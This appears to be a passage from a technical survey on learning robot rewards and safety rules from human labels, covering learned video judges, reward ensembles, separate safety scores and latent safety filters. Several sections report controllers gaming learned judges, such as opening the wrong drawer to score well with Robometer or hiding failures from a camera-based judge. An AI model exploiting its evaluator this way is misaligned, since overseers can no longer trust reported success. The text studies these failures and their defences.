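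Anyone who reads the arm's rule can see why flipping the block scores well, and can add a requirement that the top face be above the bottom one. A neural network is harder to inspect for gaps. But people comparing videos would probably have rejected the flipped block immediately, even if nobody had anticipated it.

Krakovna and colleagues warn that a specification that has worked so far may fail once a better learning algorithm finds a loophole that a weaker one missed.

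### The wrong drawer

Researchers now often use general-purpose AI models to judge robot videos instead of asking people about every clip. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, Robometer, which uses eight frames of a run to estimate the probability that the robot succeeded. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but sometimes opened the upper one.

The table gives the percentage of runs with each result. "True result" means that the simulator reported how far the middle drawer had opened.

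| Controller | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true result | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on a corrected Robometer score | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

An engineer who checked only the success rate would have thought that training on Robometer was going well. Robometer's overall accuracy also looked good, since it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures were runs in which the robot achieved very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

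Before training, successes had an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. Training makes a kind of run more common if it scores above average, even if another kind scores higher. In a simple model, training multiplies the frequency of each kind of run by e^(kr), where r is its score and k is the strength of the training, and then rescales the frequencies to total 100%. If k is 2 and every run gets the average score for its kind, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer runs from 14% to 23%, both replacing runs in which little happened.

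Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict the results of a second task, stacking a cube of a particular colour. They expected training on Robometer to increase wrong-cube stacks in one of three set-ups. In that set-up, such stacks rose from 20% of runs to 69%, and in the other two they fell to zero. Engineers can run the same check before training by labelling a few hundred runs of the original controller and comparing the average scores, which is much less work than labelling the 5,040 runs in one round of training.

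To compute the corrected score, a program put every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, rendered new images of the scene, and had Robometer score those. Opening the wrong drawer then looked like doing nothing. This correction needs a simulator during training, but the improvement carried over to the real robot. The difference on the real robot is uncertain because each row of the table covers only 120 real trials.

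Another judge, RoboReward, had already shown the same weakness. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced the newer judge, reported that RoboReward often gave the maximum score to a robot handling the wrong object.

A judge can also start missing a larger share of failures even when nobody trains against it. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm put a cube in a tray while an AI model judged the final picture from a low front camera. If the gripper was still holding the cube just below the tray's rim, the rim hid the gap beneath it. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 such failures, but none of 160 in which the gripper held the cube above the rim.

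The controller learned only from runs that the simulator had confirmed as successes, and its success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. Failures in which the gripper was still holding the cube became much rarer, but the judge accepted 50% of them, up from 31%. The share of all runs in which the judge missed such a failure fell from 5.0% to 0.9%. However, the judge's original error rate no longer described the remaining failures. This result comes from one task with a simple controller, and part of the change came from how the researchers fitted that controller.

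### Fresh labels and second opinions

One remedy is to keep asking people for judgements during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the results were poor. In the game Pong, one controller learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips had come from a controller that played almost at random, so they gave little evidence about such behaviour. With newer clips, people can see what the controller is doing now and object to it.

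New labels only help if people can recognise the mistake, which they couldn't do with the robot hand. The controller also has to make the mistake before anyone can label it, which is usually fine in a simulator but not when a child is nearby. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) describes a way to collect some failures deliberately. People move a robot's arm by hand through failed attempts and grade each one from 0 to 1.

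Adding a second camera may help more than collecting more labels from the first. Guan and colleagues also ran experiments in which the judge chose the runs that the controller learned from. In the worst of eight settings, the final success rate was 75.6%. It rose to 94.0% when runs also had to pass from a second viewpoint, and was 97.0% when the simulator chose the runs. A side view would presumably also have exposed the hovering hand.

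Another remedy is to estimate how uncertain a reward predictor's scores are. Christiano and colleagues trained three predictors on different samples of the comparisons, averaged their scores, and asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. On some tasks, choosing clips this way made performance worse.

Averaging the judges' scores gives little protection against exploitation. Suppose three judges score a carry at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and all give a safe alternative 0.3. The first carry wins with an average of 0.4 because one judge badly overrated it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) therefore tests more cautious rules. One uses the lowest score, which would choose the safe carry here. Another subtracts a penalty when the judges disagree. Using the lowest score protects the robot as long as at least one judge doesn't overrate the behaviour,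 but it can also make the robot too cautious.

If all the judges share an error, they will agree and still be wrong. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found several cases in language models where groups of judges failed to prevent exploitation. Three predictors trained on the same misleading videos of the robot hand would probably all have approved of hovering.

### A separate score for safety

A single learned score lets a gain in one respect make up for harm in another, as in the driving models that ranked hitting a pedestrian above hitting a vehicle. Suppose a fast carry earns 5 points for speed and loses 3 for spilling some sauce, while a slow, clean carry earns 1. The fast carry scores higher, with 2 points. If a separate model estimates the spill and spilling is limited to 1 point, the robot can't choose the fast carry, however much time it saves.

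*Safe RLHF* (2023) applies this idea to language models. People compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and a separate model learns from each set of comparisons. Training then maximises helpfulness while limiting harm. The researchers ran this process for three rounds, collecting new comparisons in each.

The limit is only as good as the model that estimates harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained system will respect the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) adds the familiar problem that comparisons give only relative scores. Judging safety separately also doesn't solve the problem of the 1,000 carries, since the judge there assessed only safety and a single miss was enough to cause the problem.

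### When comparisons mix several aims

People may not have judged safety separately from their other preferences. If one person likes a fast ride and another a slow one, their choices will reflect both speed and safety, with no record of which mattered in each case. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, tried to recover the safety rule that such people share.

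Lin and Brown model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty, −K, for every unsafe step. If K is large enough, everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. For example, if a trajectory has 100 steps and the personal reward at each step is between −1 and 1, two trajectories can differ by at most 200 in personal reward, so any K above 200 is large enough. Lin and Brown prove that, with unlimited comparisons, a single learned score would then rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

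But that score also reflects people's personal goals. If most of them prefer to go slowly, a robot with an urgent delivery will lose reward for hurrying even when hurrying is safe. The proposed method instead infers groups of people with similar goals and learns a way of behaving, or skill, for each group. For a new task, a higher-level controller switches between these skills to maximize the task reward. Since each skill should avoid what everyone considers unsafe, the combination should mostly avoid it too.

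The table gives averages over six simulated environments where robots had to avoid certain areas or stay below a speed limit. Task reward is relative to a method given the true safety rule, and violations are relative to training on the task reward alone.

| What the controller learned from | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and one score from mixed comparisons, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
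| Skills from mixed comparisons (two versions) | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| Task reward and a score from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Task reward and the true safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The skills removed at least 97% of the violations on average, though one version left 17% of them in one environment. The skills were also less affected by unbalanced data. When one goal accounted for ten times as many comparisons as each of the others, their average results got worse by less than 0.02, compared with at least 0.1 for the single score.

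The safety-only comparisons gave the best results of all the learned methods. If people can answer a separate question about safety, it is probably better to ask it than to infer the answer from mixed choices later.

In these experiments, a program, not people, made every choice by computing it from the true rewards, including the shared penalty. When the researchers reversed some of the choices at random, violations increased. Real people may not share such a strict rule. The 14 annotators unanimously preferred a car to pass close to a pedestrian instead of changing lanes, and a method based on shared judgements would have learned that preference too.

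## A robot arm that learns what counts as a spill

Nakamura and colleagues used camera images labeled safe or unsafe to stop a real robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. Unlike comparisons between two clips, these labels show whether each image is acceptable. The researchers combined the labels with a method from control theory that finds the last moment at which the robot can still prevent a spill, and they call the result a latent safety filter.

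Anyone can see from a photo that there are sweets on the table, but a rule written in positions and distances would need the position of every sweet, and the cameras can't see inside the bag. Even with all the positions, an engineer would have to model how the arm, the soft bag, the sweets and the table push on one another. Simpler rules don't work well either. Lifting the bag by its open end is safe, but pulling it up sharply by its closed end empties it, so a ban on lifting would be too strict and a height limit would restrict the wrong thing.

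### The point of no return

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for finding the states from which no action can prevent a failure. It starts with a failure set and a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative when state s is a failure. From these it computes a value function V(s), the lowest margin that the system will ever reach from s if it always takes the safest action:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

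Here f(s, a) is the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s. The value of a state is the smaller of its own margin and the value of the best state the robot can reach next.

Suppose there are three possible states: the bag is resting on the table, the bag is upside down with the sweets sliding towards the opening, or the sweets are already on the table. From the resting state, the robot can hold still or yank the bag, which starts the sweets sliding. Once they are sliding, nothing the robot does can prevent the spill. To solve the equation, we start with V equal to the margins and apply the equation repeatedly until V stops changing.

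| State | Margin | Possible next states | Calculation | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 2 | Resting, sliding | min(2, max(2, −1)) | 2 |
| Sliding | 1 | Spilled | min(1, −1) | −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | Spilled | min(−1, −1) | −1 |

The sliding state has a positive margin because no sweets have left the bag yet, but its value is negative because they are certain to fall out. The filter predicts the state a proposed action would lead to and checks that state's value. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it takes the safest action available, which here is to hold still instead of yanking.

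REVEL's shield also kept the system out of states from which it could not recover, but each of its invariants covered only states that one simple controller could keep safe. The states with a value of zero or more form the largest set in which at least one controller could keep the system safe.

### Replacing the formulas with networks

The classical method needs a description of the state, a formula for how the state changes and a margin function. Nakamura and colleagues learn all three from data.

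A network called an encoder turns camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state. The list has 544 numbers in the simplest experiment and about 98,000 on the real arm. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. Together, the two networks are the world model.

A classifier replaces the margin function. Training pushes the classifier's output above some positive number for images labelled safe and below the corresponding negative number for images labelled unsafe.

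A grid of points is impractical with hundreds of variables, so reinforcement learning finds an approximate value function and a safe policy by trial and error inside the world model. This spills no real sweets, but the world model can predict spills only if its training data included some.

Reinforcement learning also needs a slightly different equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

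The discount factor γ, which is a little below 1, guarantees a single solution, whereas in the original equation any value from −1 to 2 would work for the resting bag. But it also weakens early warnings. If γ is 0.9, the sliding state gets 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, still negative. If the sweets took seven steps to slide out, however, the state at the start of the slide would get about +0.04, although the spill was already certain. A γ closer to 1 or a switching threshold above zero reduces this problem. Nakamura and colleagues used thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 in their arm experiments to allow for numerical errors and delays.

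### A car, some blocks and a bag of sweets

They tested the filter on three tasks, and people supplied the labels for only one of them.

| Task | Failure | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | The car is inside a round obstacle | A program that knew the car's true position |
| Simulated arm lifting a block from between two others | Either of the other blocks has toppled | The simulator, which measured the blocks' angles |
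| Real arm handling an open bag | Sweets have spilled | People, who labelled the images by hand |

The car allows an exact comparison because it has only three variables, few enough for a program to compute the true value function on a grid. The learned filter achieved an F1 score of 0.984 out of 1 when judging whether states were safe. This score combines the share of states the filter called safe that really were safe with the share of safe states it recognised. A filter that also used reinforcement learning, but was given the true state and the true rule, scored 0.987.

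The researchers then started the car in 250 states from which a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle. The learned safe policy avoided it from 240 of them, and the policy given the true information avoided it from 246. Using images reduced performance very little, but anyone could have written this rule in one line.

In the block task, the arm could touch, push and tilt the neighbouring blocks as long as they didn't fall. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. The classifier didn't detect the failure until step 28, when a block was on the table.

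The controller was trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, but it still toppled one in 36% of 50 runs. With the filter, this fell to 20%, and the share of runs in which the arm lifted the block safely rose from 64% to 80%. The performance of a rival filter, which estimates the risk of a violation, depended heavily on its threshold. Violations occurred in 28% of runs at one setting and 22% at a stricter one, but the arm failed to finish the task in 70% of runs at the stricter setting.

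For the bag, the researchers recorded 1,300 runs on the real arm. In 1,000 runs the arm moved at random, in 150 a person steered it to pick up the bag safely, and in 150 a person made it spill the contents. They then tested the filter on a deliberately bad controller, which had learned from demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end. Nothing spilled in those demonstrations only because the bag's opening had been secretly sealed.

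This controller spilled sweets from an open bag in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, a fall of 63.6%. Three of those four runs lost a single sweet, and the other lost 24% of the bag. A well-trained controller lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with it. The samples are small, and the 63.6% fall was measured on a poor controller, whereas a filter would have much less to prevent with a competent one.

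### What is left of the guarantee

Reachability analysis takes the failure set and the dynamics as given, just as any proof takes φ and M as given. Here a classifier supplies φ, a learned world model supplies M, and reinforcement learning only approximates the solution. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. They add that their practical version "currently lacks formal assurances" because errors in any of the learned parts can affect the result.

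Some errors arise because the camera can't detect what matters for safety. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had an arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. A program generated the labels from infrared camera data. A filter that could use infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but one with only an ordinary camera failed to lift it in 17.

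They then trained a world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the ordinary camera. It still couldn't measure the temperature, so it tended to lift the pan too early and at less consistent temperatures.

In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The researchers labelled a run as a failure when more than five grains were visible outside the bottle. An ordinary camera can show a spill after it happens, but it can't show whether a closed-looking bottle is full. In over half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

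Kim and colleagues corrected for the models' overly optimistic predictions by choosing a threshold for each model that should let through about 12% of spills. Both versions then spilled in 14% of 50 runs with a full bottle, so the lack of touch no longer made the robot less safe. It did make the robot less useful. With an empty bottle, which is always safe to tilt, the camera-only version completed the movement in 18% of runs, compared with 60% for the version with touch.

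A hidden quantity can also make every check that relies on the latent state fail. Suppose the true safety margin is 1 − x − y, and the encoder keeps x but drops y. The robot does nothing, so x stays at 0. If y starts at 0 and stays there, the margin is always 1. If y starts at 0.1 and doubles every second, the margin turns negative in the fourth second. The latent state is identical in both cases and the world model predicts it perfectly, so no monitor that receives only latent states and actions can distinguish the two cases.

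Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, use a system like this to prove that a perfect latent model doesn't guarantee safety. They also show that a guarantee can survive if the hidden quantity fades or can do only limited harm, provided designers add two margins. One covers the world model's prediction errors, and the other covers how much true safety can vary among states with the same encoding. But calculating the second margin requires the true state and the true safety function, and someone who trained a classifier because they couldn't write a definition of "spilled" has neither.

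### When the robot meets something new

Nakamura and colleagues trained their filter only on red Skittles bags. When they replayed a lift known to be unsafe, the filter also prevented spills from green and purple bags, and on a table with a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. The researchers suspect that the world model had not learned how these bags move, even though the image encoder could recognise them as similar.

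A wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that was missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will jump out of the area to a safe place. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that optimisation can favour such errors, which was also the problem with learned judges.

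Seo and colleagues address this by training several networks to predict the next latent state. The predictions tend to agree in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones. When they differ by more than a set threshold, the filter treats the situation as a failure, so the reachability calculation also finds ways to avoid unfamiliar situations.

The researchers tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table covers 1,000 starting positions.

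| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The new filter prevented a third of the failures that remained with the original one, but it replaced about five times as many actions. On a real arm playing Jenga, it also had a lower failure rate than the original when the researchers replayed 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed.

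Seo and colleagues set the threshold using only familiar data, so its statistical guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one. The guarantee doesn't cover the more dangerous mistake of treating an unfamiliar situation as familiar.

Like groups of learned judges, these networks can agree and still be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery area where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. The networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts its switching threshold as the robot moves. That filter also failed in this test, because it checks whether the value function is consistent with itself, and a value function learned from a wrong world model can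 pass that check.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. If recent predictions have been poor, their filter evaluates a range of latent states around the next prediction and uses the lowest value. In the slippery area, this made the filter steer away in time.

Cao and Bansal also tested the method on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the method prevented twice as many failures as the best rival filter. It can respond only after it observes an error, which might be too late if the first error causes the spill. Cao and Bansal say it provides no formal safety guarantee.

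### Giving the rule as a picture

Each of these filters has one fixed failure set. A household robot might have to keep sweets out of one part of the table today and collect them there tomorrow. Changing a learned rule like this would normally take new labels and more training.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user show the robot a picture of what to avoid. The filter counts the current latent state as a failure if it is too similar to the picture. During training, a program picks images at random from the world model's data and treats each one as the forbidden outcome, so the value function learns to handle many possible rules. A separate set of labelled pairs determines the similarity threshold.

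On a simulated car, the filter had an F1 score of 0.971 across 50 different pictures, compared with 0.980 for a filter trained on one fixed obstacle. Its safe policy avoided the obstacle from 92.4% of the starting states where that was possible, compared with 90.8% for the fixed filter's policy. The user can therefore change the rule with almost no loss of accuracy, at least in this simple task.

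Agrawal and colleagues then had a real arm sweep chocolates across a table. In 30 replayed runs, the chocolates were within the threshold distance of the forbidden place less than 2% of the time. They also compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained to protect a different region. When the picture showed a place between two of these regions, only AnySafe recognised the danger.

A photo of chocolates beside a cup could mean "keep chocolates away from the cup" or "keep everything out of this corner". AnySafe avoids this ambiguity because its designers decided in advance that similarity meant closeness in position, so the user chooses only the place to avoid. Programs computed the similarity labels from the car's position and from the chocolates' pixel coordinates. Without training on these labels, the car filter's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe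 states, fell from 94% to 76%. The method handles only pictures from the world model's training data, so a user can't yet specify a completely new hazard by photographing it.

Constraints stated in words can be more specific. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one filter that accepts constraints as sentences. The filter reduced violations in simulated tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a table, and it partly generalized to constraints it had not seen in training. As with the written household rules, what a sentence forbids depends on how a model interprets it.

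### Refusing too much

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that switching abruptly to the safest action could prevent a spill but also stop the arm from lifting the bag. Their new filter searches for the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the value from falling too fast, so it can guide the arm towards a safer grip. On the real arm, the new filter raised the share of runs that were both safe and successful from 38% to 80%.

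For this to work, the value has to fall gradually as the robot gets closer to a spill. The output of a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels tends to jump at the boundary, so most actions look equally safe until the last moment. The researchers changed the training to smooth out the jump but kept the yes-or-no labels, because people find it much easier to say whether an image shows a spill than to score how close it is to one.

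Part of the excess caution comes from the encoder. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball moving through a maze with a randomly placed block. The simulator labelled an action as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. They compared three filters that used these labels in different ways, and set each filter's threshold so that it should accept only about 2% of hazards.

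| Where the labels were used | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Block hazards accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in a classifier added to the finished world model | 30% | 39% | 15% |
| Also in training the world model | 32% | 32% | 12% |
| In a separate encoder, trained only on safety | 16% | 72% | 3% |

With no filter, the ball also reached 72% of its goals, but it hit a wall or the block in nearly half of the runs. With the separate encoder, it hit one of them in about 7% of runs.

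The ordinary world model was not tracking the block, although the block was clearly visible in the images. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86% of pairs.

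All three filters met the 2% target, because the target covered all hazards together and most of them came from the walls. As with Robometer and the wrong drawer, engineers would find the weakness only by testing that kind of failure separately.
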